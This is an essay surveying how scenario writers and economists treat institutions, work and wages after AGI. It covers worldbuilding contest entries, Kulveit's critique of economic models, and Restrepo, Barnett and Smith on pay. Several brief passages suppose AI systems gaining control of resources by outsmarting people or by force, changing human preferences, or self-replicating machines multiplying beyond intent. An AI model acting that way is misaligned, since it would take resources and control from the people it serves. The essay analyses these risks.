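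Other finalists changed what a state consists of. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes one world governed by sortition (choosing officials by lot) and another, from a Kenyan team, in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions. In the Kenyan entry, Tuvalu, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas, moves online. The Future of Life Institute notes that the real Tuvalu announced something similar a few months later.

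These entries are most inventive about government. This may be partly because the form included questions about how national power had changed, how countries regulated new technology, and what new social institution had mattered, but no similar questions about money.

### Work, wealth and companies

Paid work becomes optional or rare in three of the five worlds. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) is the most precise, putting the share of working-age Americans who neither have nor want a job at 38% in 2024, 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. In *Core Central*, people are becoming free of the need to work, and AI avatars serve as teachers, doctors and diplomats. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, nobody has to work for a living, but the ambitious can still make fortunes building cities and power plants, and others earn money from hobbies such as hosting parties or entering competitions.

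In *Hall of Mirrors*, AI could in theory replace every white-collar worker, but most organisations keep their staff, who spend their time on office politics and on therapy from AIs to recover from it. Vassar regards most economic activity in this world as political redistribution to whoever bothers to fight for a share, so a job gives people a position from which to claim income. This is a better explanation for keeping office jobs than *AI 2027* gives for its leaders and managers who go on pretending to work, but it holds only if people can't agree on a simpler way to share out the money.

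The same entry is the only one of the five in which the monetary system breaks down. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, and cryptocurrency makes it impossible to tell how much anyone owns. Kidnapping rings keep some of the best records of personal wealth, and start-ups buy the records to find investors. Most people have negative net worth but still receive credit as a matter of policy. Vassar describes this as welfare paid through seigniorage, the profit an issuer makes by creating money.

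The other entries mostly change who gets the money. The podcast's host told Yass that many entries included some form of basic income, which needs a currency and someone able to pay it. In Wood's scenario, automated factories fund a citizens' dividend, and inequality falls in the 2030s because governments close tax loopholes and voters support redistribution. The dividend therefore depends on states that can still tax. *Peace Through Prophecy* also depends on money, because its method of making laws only works if traders still care about winning bets when nobody has to earn a living.

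*To Light* makes the most radical change to wealth, giving each person an equal share of humanity's future resources, including those in space. *AI 2040* also hands out space claims, but lets people trade them against existing fortunes. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that starting over from equality and giving everybody the best possible financial advice might keep the distribution fair indefinitely, but was unsure whether further redistribution would be needed. Individuals still hold and manage wealth, which leaves open who would enforce the shares.

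Wood shows that entrants could ignore the suggestion about GDP. None of the timeline's 24 yearly figures is GDP, and in 2030 a group of democracies adopts an "Index of Human Flourishing" as the more important measure. *Peace Through Prophecy* still includes GDP in its index.

Companies appear often, though the rules didn't require them. Wagner was surprised by how many entries raised concerns about "megacorps". In *Hall of Mirrors*, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are the only American organisations still capable of large-scale coordinated action. *Core Central* predicts that technology companies will complain that they can't build a general AI of their own. One of its makers hoped the system would be more economically efficient than capitalism, but admitted that price signals are very useful.

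Two entries suggest how the boundaries between firms might disappear. Wood's AIs trade services with each other until, by the 2040s, it no longer makes sense to speak of "the Alphabet AGI" or "the Tencent AGI". Yass imagines people spending most of their waking hours in virtual reality, where meeting an outsider is as easy as meeting a colleague, and thinks this might make it quite difficult to keep organisations separate.

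### What an entry is evidence of

Readers can infer almost nothing about an entrant's expectations from the survival of the United States in a contest entry. The departures are more informative because the rules discouraged them. Yass entered partly because forum readers had called the task impossible, and looked for flaws in their argument. The *Core Central* team brought its states close to dissolution when it could have left them unchanged. When several teams independently kept companies or a basic income, which the rules never mentioned, they probably found those institutions easy to imagine and easy for judges to accept.

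Vassar wanted to include a 2032 election in which the Democratic establishment allows blatant fraud to install the comedian Jon Stewart as president, but the team dropped it because another member, Matija Franklin, thought it too controversial. Vassar also did not expect the institutions in this world to last, and put the chance that it would collapse well before 2045 at more than 70%. Team entries are also compromises. One of the *Core Central* makers said that the seven members first worked on their own parts and then had to make them fit together, so it is hard to attribute any single assumption to one member.

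The best-known entries are the ones the judges liked, so counting how many winners kept elections or money would partly measure the judges' taste. The other 124 teams might have chosen differently.

The framing of newer exercises also affects their results. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, set its *AI Pathways* scenarios in 2035, which leaves less time for institutions to fail. In one scenario, people deliberately build controllable tools instead of AGI, so much of the pressure on jobs and governments is absent from the start. Dwarkesh Patel, co-author of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ran an essay competition in 2026 on what countries outside the AI supply chain should do. Anyone who answers directly has to assume those countries can still act for themselves, so an essay that advises a government is weak evidence that its author expects governments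 to last.

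## Arguments for and against assuming continuity

The Future of Life Institute told entrants which institutions to keep. Economists who write about AI have no such rules, but most of their models still include firms, private owners, wages and a government that can tax. They can give four reasons for this. The first, that institutions have outlasted earlier technologies, is the only one that is direct evidence about the long run. The others are that existing laws and owners will shape the transition, that a model has to hold something fixed, and that policymakers need to recognise the world it describes.

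### The track record

Cunningham quotes a post in which the economist John Horton expects AI to be good for workers and consumers because past technologies mostly were. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites an analysis by Jones (2026) showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread.

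However, institutions can change a lot while growth stays steady. Over the same 150 years, rich countries gave women the vote and stopped exchanging their currencies for gold. The record suggests that some workable set of institutions will survive a new technology, but not that any particular institution will.

The record is also short. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) opens with a passage by the economist Steven Landsburg, who points out that for nearly all of the last 100,000 years almost everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Sustained growth began only a couple of centuries ago. Someone in 1750 who relied on the track record would have predicted that incomes would stay flat and been badly wrong. Cunningham makes a similar reply to Horton, calling the United States' 90-year good run an anomaly.

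A bigger difficulty is that earlier technologies took over only some of people's work. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that no economic law makes new technologies create jobs. In Korinek's account, pay rose after the Industrial Revolution because workers were scarce, since their numbers could not be multiplied like those of machines. A company can copy an AI worker by starting up another data centre, which removes that scarcity.

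The track record is better evidence for some institutions than for others. Land registries never depended on workers being scarce, so their survival through industrialisation is some reason to expect them to survive AGI. Wages rose because workers were scarce, so their rise is little evidence about a world in which workers are plentiful. Kulveit accepts that assuming an unchanged structure mostly worked for earlier technologies, including the internet, so the dispute is over whether AGI is similar enough to them for the assumption to work again.

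### Laws, models and policymakers

Existing law could decide a great deal during the transition. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth would cut American federal debt by 39% of GDP after three decades. Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP. For example, Social Security pensions rise with prices rather than wages once people retire, so retirees would miss out on much of the new wealth because of a formula that wasn't designed with AI in mind.

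But Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would leave the rules unchanged. Policymakers have kept revenue and most kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, so some of the projected saving may never happen. Inherited law is therefore a good guide to how the transition starts, but less so to how it ends. It affects the long run mainly through decisions that are hard to undo, such as who owns the first very profitable AIs.

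The argument from modelling is that nobody can let everything vary at once, and holding institutions fixed lets a researcher isolate the effects of automation. Kulveit describes economic reasoning as projecting an extremely complicated reality onto something like ten numbers and a few equations. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that macroeconomic models of AI are still in their infancy and focus mainly on automating labour. These are reasons to build simple models first, but unlike the other arguments, they give no evidence that the institutions in those models will last, even through the transition.

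Horton says that many of the best post-war economists were less accurate about the Soviet Union's fate than an ordinary member of the John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist American group. This may be a reason for economists to avoid grand predictions, as Horton suggests. It is also an example of how they can go wrong by assuming a state will survive.

Assuming continuity makes scenarios easier to communicate to policymakers, who need a recognisable world. Dynan and colleagues build on the Congressional Budget Office's official projections, so a legislator can see how AI would change a familiar baseline. This is useful mostly during the transition, while legislators are still making the decisions.

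Familiarity might also help to keep an institution going, because voters may insist on it, but this works only as long as governments have to care what voters want. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. In it, 67% thought this future would be mostly bad. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose a public programme offering jobs to everyone and 31% chose a universal monthly payment. Such support for public jobs would explain the "makeshift government jobs" in *AI 2027*.

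### The premises Kulveit identifies

In February 2026, Kulveit argued that economists writing about AGI change the parameters of their models, such as the rate of productivity growth, but keep the structure. The structure includes who can own things, who consumes and what counts as a worker. Kulveit thinks most of this modelling is irrelevant or misleading, and that its readers would be better off admitting they don't know what will happen.

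One hidden premise is that only humans consume. In standard models, firms pursue profit, but the profit eventually goes to people, who spend it on what they want. Kulveit argues that if AIs owned capital and spent the returns on their own goals, that spending should probably count as consumption too. Output could then rise while people became poorer. For example, if people initially consumed all output, and output then grew tenfold but AIs took 95% of it, people would have half as much as before. One commenter doubted that AIs would consume so much, since an AI that buys equipment to become more productive is investing.

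Economists also usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave their origins to other disciplines. Kulveit's comparison of adults to a five-year-old suggests that AIs could easily change those preferences. Laws protect children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit thinks adults might need similar protection from AIs. Economists could then no longer assume that adults choose what is good for them.

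*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines how AI affects the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem still holds if every AI is a tool. If AIs choose on people's behalf or shape what they want, it needs further conditions, because people's preferences may no longer be their own. The survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites research that questions whether language models themselves have stable preferences.

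Models of competition also assume a known number of competitors. People can copy, split and merge AIs, so a thousand copies of one AI bidding against each other might count as a thousand competitors or just one. A model would predict low prices in the first case and monopoly prices in the second. A commenter suggested adding market power to Kulveit's list, because most economic models assume near-perfect competition and AI seems likely to concentrate power among hardware makers.

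The last of these premises is that capital and labour are different. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. The farmer can do both, but nobody can own the farmer or quickly produce more farmers. People could own and copy an AI like a tractor, but it could also learn and invent like a farmer. Kulveit notes that the distinction was already unclear in slave economies. The distinction affects the labour share, because an AI's earnings count as capital income if someone owns it, and it is unclear how to count them if the AI owns itself.

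### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit's 0.6% comes from multiplying together ten assumptions' probabilities of 60% each. The 60% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each assumption had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of all ten holding would be 35%.

The figure changes if the assumptions are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that governments keep AI under control, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of holding if they succeed and a 30% chance if they fail. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 17%. Such a link seems likely, since AIs that remained tools would not own capital, spend money on their own goals or set out to change what people want.

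One assumption can also make another less likely. Kulveit criticizes some economists for assuming that comparative advantage will keep people in useful work while also assuming that companies can copy AIs like any other capital. If companies can copy AIs this way, people's work is less likely to stay valuable, so the chance that both assumptions hold is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

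The chance that all ten assumptions are right is 0.6%. This is also the chance that the conclusion is right only if one wrong assumption would be enough to make it wrong. If a conclusion depends on only three of the ten, the chance rises to 22%.

Kulveit defines a crucial consideration as one that can flip the result, but two flips can cancel out. If each failed assumption reversed a yes-or-no answer, the answer would still be correct whenever an even number failed. The chance of that is almost exactly 50%, so the economist's answer would be about as reliable as a coin toss. Kulveit is right that confidence should fall quickly as untested assumptions accumulate, but how far it falls depends on the model and the question.

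### Replies to the critique

One commenter agreed that a rigorous model can mislead but was disappointed that Kulveit gave no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail. The commenter didn't see why AI consumers or changeable preferences would undermine forecasts of explosive growth or of a falling labour share.

Kulveit answered by pointing to two works from a footnote, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Kulveit put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel. Kulveit added that the mistake was so common in academic economics that it was easier to name people who avoid it, and gave Korinek as the main example.

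Acemoglu's paper is an odd example. It forecasts small effects over about ten years, and critics mostly dispute two parameters, the number of tasks AI will be able to do and the cost savings on each. Acemoglu could be badly wrong about both even if every institution in the model survived.

Trammell and Patel's essay is a better example, because it concerns who will own the wealth of a fully automated economy. The commenter thought the essay needed only a short disclaimer that it assumes AIs do what people want and that law and markets survive. Kulveit replied that it also matters whose wishes the AIs follow. For example, a philanthropist might set up a foundation run by AIs to advance science. The foundation would keep its intellectual property and reinvest its earnings, and no human could intervene, even if the founder had second thoughts. The AIs would follow their instructions perfectly,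 yet no person would receive the income.

The commenter answered that AIs could equally well invest on behalf of human owners, and that this would take only fairly minimal alignment. Both arrangements seem possible. The difference matters for forecasts of how rich people will be but not for forecasts of total output, so Kulveit's critique is much stronger against claims about distribution than against claims about growth.

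*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that comes closer to the kind of example the commenter wanted. Machines in this model can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. Because the machines can reproduce, the standard conclusion about markets fails, and prices don't direct resources to where they are useful.

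Cunningham shows that economists can also get radical results without changing the structure. Cunningham assumes that the United States starts with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and that their number doubles every year. In a standard model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce with capital held fixed multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. (Cunningham gives an increase of a third, which is too low for this formula.) Once capital catches up, output roughly doubles every year.

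Slow adoption would not delay this for long. After five doublings, the economy could produce 32 times its original output, so closing just 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output in a year would double actual output. But this result also casts doubt on the model, because an economy that doubled every year would put enormous strain on the courts, tax offices and elections that the model assumes. Cunningham expects politics to change radically too.

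Another commenter, who has a master's degree in economics, asked why anyone should model a world in which AIs own property and can easily change what people want. The commenter argued that economics exists to improve human lives, and that people in that world would no longer be making policy. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the transition, but it doesn't justify ignoring the long run, because decisions during the transition could determine whether such a world comes about.

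### How Korinek avoids some of the premises

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of conference slides by Korinek (2018), begins with an observer from another galaxy who sees people and machines interacting and can't tell which of them is in charge.

In ordinary economics, humans consume, supply labour and have preferences, while machines absorb investment and supply capital. Korinek describes both in the same terms. Each kind of entity supplies something useful for production and absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself. Output is

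Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are the labour of humans and machines, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Humans absorb Xʰ and machines absorb Xᵐ, and the two add up to Y.

Machines that are not very productive compete with people for resources, but if they are productive enough, having more of them can support more people. How much each side gets depends on its command over resources. Machines could gain that command within the system of property rights, by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it, by outsmarting people or using force. Korinek concludes that an economy of machines, by machines and for machines is possible.

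This approach drops the assumption that only humans consume and the sharp distinction between capital and labour. It also treats property rights as one of several ways to divide resources. But it still counts the entities of each kind, so it doesn't resolve the problem of AIs that copy and merge. It also can't give the unemployment rate in a particular year, which a finance ministry would want to know.

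In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek blames a "human-centric mindset" for hiding how replaceable many human skills are. In the slides for *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) writes that economists have thought a lot about AI as a calculator or an adviser but have "barely begun" to think about AI that makes decisions for people or sets its own objectives. He also distinguishes there between an AI that achieves its operator's goals and one that serves society's, which is close to Kulveit's point about the foundation.

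Korinek also uses conventional models. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how the arrival of AGI affects wages as automation races against capital accumulation. They keep capital and labour separate because they are studying wages. Kulveit's objections apply more directly to this model than to a forecast for the next few years, because the model explicitly covers AGI.

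### Testing the charge on work from 2026

Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios cover the next 30 years. In the scenario with the largest effects, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects. Unemployment ends up 2 points higher, and the share of people working or looking for work 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The federal government, its debt and its pension system all still exist.

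*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, looks only as far as 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs, and the economy is growing at 15.4% a year. By 2030, the economy has gained almost as much from AI as it does over 30 years in the most profound scenario of Dynan and colleagues.

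| Scenario | Period | GDP compared with no further AI effects | Unemployment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | To 2030 | 1.6% higher | 3.9%, up from 3.8% | 59%, down from 60% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | To 2030 | 8.3% higher | 4.6% | 56% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | To 2030 | 32% higher | 11.9% | 45% |
| Dynan and colleagues, fourth | 30 years | 35% higher | 2 points higher | Nearly changes places with capital's share |

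Dynan and colleagues define their scenarios by economic effects rather than by what AI can do. They present the scenarios as illustrations, attach no probabilities to them and don't claim that the fourth describes AGI, so an objection about AGI can't refute them. They also consider new institutions, including a universal basic income and a national investment fund that would own shares in companies. They calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

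The study marks its limits less carefully. Dynan and colleagues list three possibilities they leave out, all milder than the fourth scenario: AI has little effect, it helps lower-paid workers most, or people use their higher earnings to work less. The list doesn't include a world in which AI does nearly all the work, although this could easily happen within 30 years. Readers could therefore mistake the fourth scenario for the upper end of what is possible.

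Korinek and colleagues come closer to what Kulveit describes. They change the parameters but keep the structure, writing that "the mechanics are the same in every scenario" and that the scenarios differ in size and speed. Kulveit had praised the lead author, an economist, for avoiding this mistake.

Assuming continuity isn't necessarily a mistake over four years. In the extreme scenario, people still do half the cognitive work and nearly all the physical work, so wages, firms and taxes would probably still exist. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. They also say that they omit political economy, catastrophic risks and financial disruption. Their approach is close to the narrow, clearly labelled modelling that Kulveit accepts.

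Assuming that institutions stay fixed can also show where they would come under strain. In the extreme scenario, it would take about 9% of GDP to hold cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and they leave open which institutions could deliver them.

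It is harder to say whether the extreme scenario is meant to describe AGI. In that scenario, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030, but people use it for only 60% of that work. Korinek and colleagues compare the scenario with research on AGI-driven growth and with *AI 2027*. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's version for the public, says the scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself.

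Yet the model contains very little of this. Faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues describe as probably a lower bound. If AI were improving itself, it might not stop at 80% of cognitive work, and it would be bold to assume unchanged mechanics for even four years. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario made more sense as a thought experiment, and that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

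Kulveit's charge applies better to a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, which Cunningham discusses. Its "rapid" scenario has AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, with robots that can navigate any home. This is close to AGI, but the experts expected it to add only 1.5% to GDP growth over 2025–2050, compared with slow progress.

Some people have defended these forecasts as an average of very good and very bad outcomes. Cunningham answers that the range should then be much wider. Even the experts' pessimistic estimates were higher when they assumed rapid progress, so they don't seem to have been worried about a collapse. They appear to have treated something close to AGI as a helpful but fairly ordinary technology for 20 years after its arrival.

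## Wages and employment

Most forecasts by economists still have a labour market, including those that come close to describing AGI. Scenarios often conflate three claims about the survival of work: that some people still have jobs, that a job still pays enough to live on, and that most income still comes from work.

People could keep their jobs but no longer earn a living wage, since almost anyone can find work if they accept low enough pay. Wages could instead rise while work became a minor source of income. If total pay doubled in an economy that grew a thousandfold, the labour share would fall from about 60% to 0.12%. In *AI 2040*, 8% of Americans still have jobs, but that figure alone is compatible with either outcome.

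Wages and the labour share have already moved in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. On their account, automation raised output enough that wages grew even though workers received a smaller share of it. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on wages and the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labour with AI. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. If an AGI could replace workers one for one in every task, the elasticity would be far above both thresholds, so in this model both wages and the labour share would fall.

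Until now, every industry has needed people somewhere. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, told Patel in a June 2026 interview that no product yet has a fully automated supply chain. Even in American computers and electronics, labour earns about half of the value, counting the people who made the parts and machines. Wages depend mainly on this need for people, which AGI with capable robots would remove.

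### Restrepo's model

Restrepo works out what would happen to pay in that case. The model divides the economy into many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each kind. The amount of a given kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power (compute) assigned to the work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labour. Output depends on all the kinds of work together, and doubling every one of them doubles output. Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a finite value for everything people do, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

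Restrepo assumes that even therapy has a finite α. He doubts that patients would insist on a human if an AI performed as well as the world's best therapists, never tired and was available at any hour. This is a strong assumption, because it means that enough compute can always make up for the absence of a person.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows, or its value rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges might be supplementary.

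Compute eventually does some or all of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its supply would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew with compute, and the shortage would get worse until it was worth using compute for that work too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute that would replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Output has become linear in compute and labour. Before AGI, machines and workers made each other more productive, but now their contributions simply add up. A worker who does a job that would otherwise take α units of compute frees those units for something else, and so earns Aα. This is the opportunity cost of the compute, meaning what it could have produced elsewhere.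 Workers do best by choosing whichever task would take the most compute to replace.

People in supplementary work that only humans do earn less than it would cost to replace them. If they earned more, employers would automate the work. Restrepo therefore expects this work to continue, but without rising pay.

The labour share can be no higher than H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power equivalent to all human brains and Q is the computing power of all computers. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, which puts eight billion people at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, compared with about 10²¹ for all of today's computers. Computing power would have to grow at least several thousandfold before the limit fell to one half. The timing is very uncertain because brain estimates are only a rough guide to the computing power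 an AI would need to do a person's job.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin, who discuss the paper in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, are more cautious about whether the labour share will fall to zero. Benzell thinks it more than 90% likely that the labour share will have fallen a long way a century after AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but less than 10% likely that it will be below 1%.

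How wages change on the way to the long run depends on whether compute or new algorithms are the main constraint. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, total wages rise steadily, though workers in a given occupation fall behind for a while as AI takes over some of their tasks. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, wages are much more erratic. Workers with the last skill that AI lacks can earn a large premium until AI acquires that skill. For the next few years, Korinek and colleagues expect wages to diverge between occupations. In their extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower by 2030 than it would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

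### Whether pay would fall below today's level

Restrepo's model also implies that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what they used to. In an efficient economy, this move cannot raise total output. The workers must already add at least that much in the economy with AGI, and competition means they earn what they add.

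This result covers workers as a group, so people in some occupations could still be worse off. It also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Benzell compares the argument to the old idea that anyone can always go into the forest and cut wood, and points out that a very powerful AI might take the wood first.

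Restrepo argues that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The second argument is less reassuring for someone who owns no land. Everyone starts with some ability to work, but land ownership is very unequal.

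Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, puts land into the equation for output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour including AGIs, K is capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor g while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by g⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter, unless technology improves enough to compensate. Doubling or quadrupling productivity during such an expansion doesn't seem hard, which fits Barnett's view that wages could keep rising for many years after AGI.

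Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall as more AIs compete for the same land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. If AIs need less energy than people do, wages could stay below what people need to survive.

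Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. Benzell thinks the average real wage is about 70% likely to be higher a century after AGI than it is today. These estimates are personal judgements. Benzell's optimism depends on people continuing to pay for some tasks that only a human can perform, while Barnett assumes that AGI can substitute for workers in every task.

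A wage below subsistence need not mean poverty. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a future in which living standards rise as wages collapse, because people live on other income, such as dividends, instead of their work. Its three writers run a company that builds automation.

### The price of an hour of AI work

If $20 of compute can replace an hour of someone's work, no employer would pay that person more than $20 an hour for the same result. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the most the person can earn is $2 an hour after one year and 20 cents after two. Tenfold is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks.

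The cost of replacing an hour of work with AI is the amount of compute it takes multiplied by the price of compute. Better software and models reduce the amount, but the price can rise if demand for chips grows. If the amount falls tenfold a year while the price triples, a $20 ceiling on the hourly wage drops to $6 after one year and $1.80 after two. If the price also rises tenfold a year, the ceiling stays at $20.

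There is some evidence of this kind of scarcity. In the June 2026 interview, Patel said that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although newer chips were much better and the world had far more compute. Smarter models had given people more valuable uses for compute. Yet the cost of a given level of performance fell steeply over much the same period, so expensive chips have only slowed the decline. Benchmark questions are also easier to hand over to AI than whole jobs, so the ceiling for a particular occupation may fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figure suggests.

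If the things workers buy also become cheaper, an hourly wage of 20 cents is consistent with Restrepo's finding that total wages don't fall. Where machines make everything from compute alone, 20 cents might buy what $20 buys now. Housing and food are harder to make cheaper, because they need land and energy, and AI companies would be bidding for both.

### Comparative advantage and copying

The best-known argument that well-paid human work will exist after AGI relies on comparative advantage, a concept from trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another producer would. A person can have a comparative advantage over AI in some tasks even if AI is better at all of them.

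*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on economics blogger Noah Smith's Noahpinion, describes a unit of compute that could provide either a medical appointment or electrical engineering. The figures below are Smith's, except for the $50, added here to complete the example.

| Producer | Value of an hour as a doctor | Value of an hour as an engineer | Engineering given up per $1 of medical care |
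|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 | $0.25 |

If the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, they produce $1,050 between them. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The human therefore gets the medical job and can earn up to $200 for the hour, even though the AI is five times better at medical work.

But this example has only one unit of compute. If a hospital can rent a second one for $100, it can run one copy of the AI as an engineer and another as a doctor. The AI's appointment now costs $100, rather than $2,000 of lost engineering. A human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so the hospital would pay at most $20 for it. Seeing patients is still the most useful thing the human can do, but it pays a tenth of what it did. If the cost of running a copy falls to $10, the human's pay falls to $2.

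Smith replies that no amount of compute makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more for AI to do, which keeps the price of compute up. This depends on people finding valuable new uses quickly enough. Trammell described to Patel a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the long trend of falling computing costs, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Smith's reply also covers only the price of compute, not the amount an AI needs for a medical appointment. If that amount fell, the human's pay would fall with it, even if every chip stayed in demand.

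In the near term, hardware limits the number of copies that can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using frontier models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so at human speed these agents would equal about 140–720 million people working 40 hours each, far fewer than the world's current workforce. With efficient open models, however, the same chips could run billions of agents, and many jobs may not need a frontier model.

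In 2026, Smith republished the 2024 post with a new introduction, stressing that good jobs for humans were possible, not certain. Smith's argument requires AI to be limited by something people don't need. Compute meets this condition, but energy and land don't, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once cars and trucks made better use of the urban land and human effort that horses needed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

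Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, and thinks most governments would act before people starved. On this view, a living wage would depend less on comparative advantage than on whether governments could still restrict the companies that own the AI.

### When employers would refuse free labour

In simple models, everyone who accepts a low enough wage finds work. But employers also have to train and supervise people, insure them and correct their mistakes. If a person's work is worth 20 cents an hour and these costs come to 30 cents, the employer loses money even when the person works for nothing.

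AI could make it harder for companies to use human workers. Patel expects companies to organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. If AIs run a thousand times faster than a person, waiting for a human to finish a one-hour task delays them by the equivalent of about six weeks of their own working time. Trammell added that slow or unreliable work on one step can spoil the whole product. Today this is a reason to keep people in jobs that AI could mostly do, because AI still makes too many mistakes, but it becomes a reason to exclude people once AI is more reliable than they are.

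Income from other sources also affects how many people work. Someone who depends on wages can't accept a job that doesn't cover food, but someone with a generous dividend could take it because it is interesting or sociable, or could decide not to work at all. A large basic income could therefore plausibly exist alongside a few low-paid jobs, as long as the jobs are cheap to supervise or somebody is willing to subsidise them.

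### Work that people buy because a human does it

These problems matter much less where customers are paying specifically for a human to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes performers, teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers. A doctor might belong to it even if AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, provided people would pay more for a human to do those parts.

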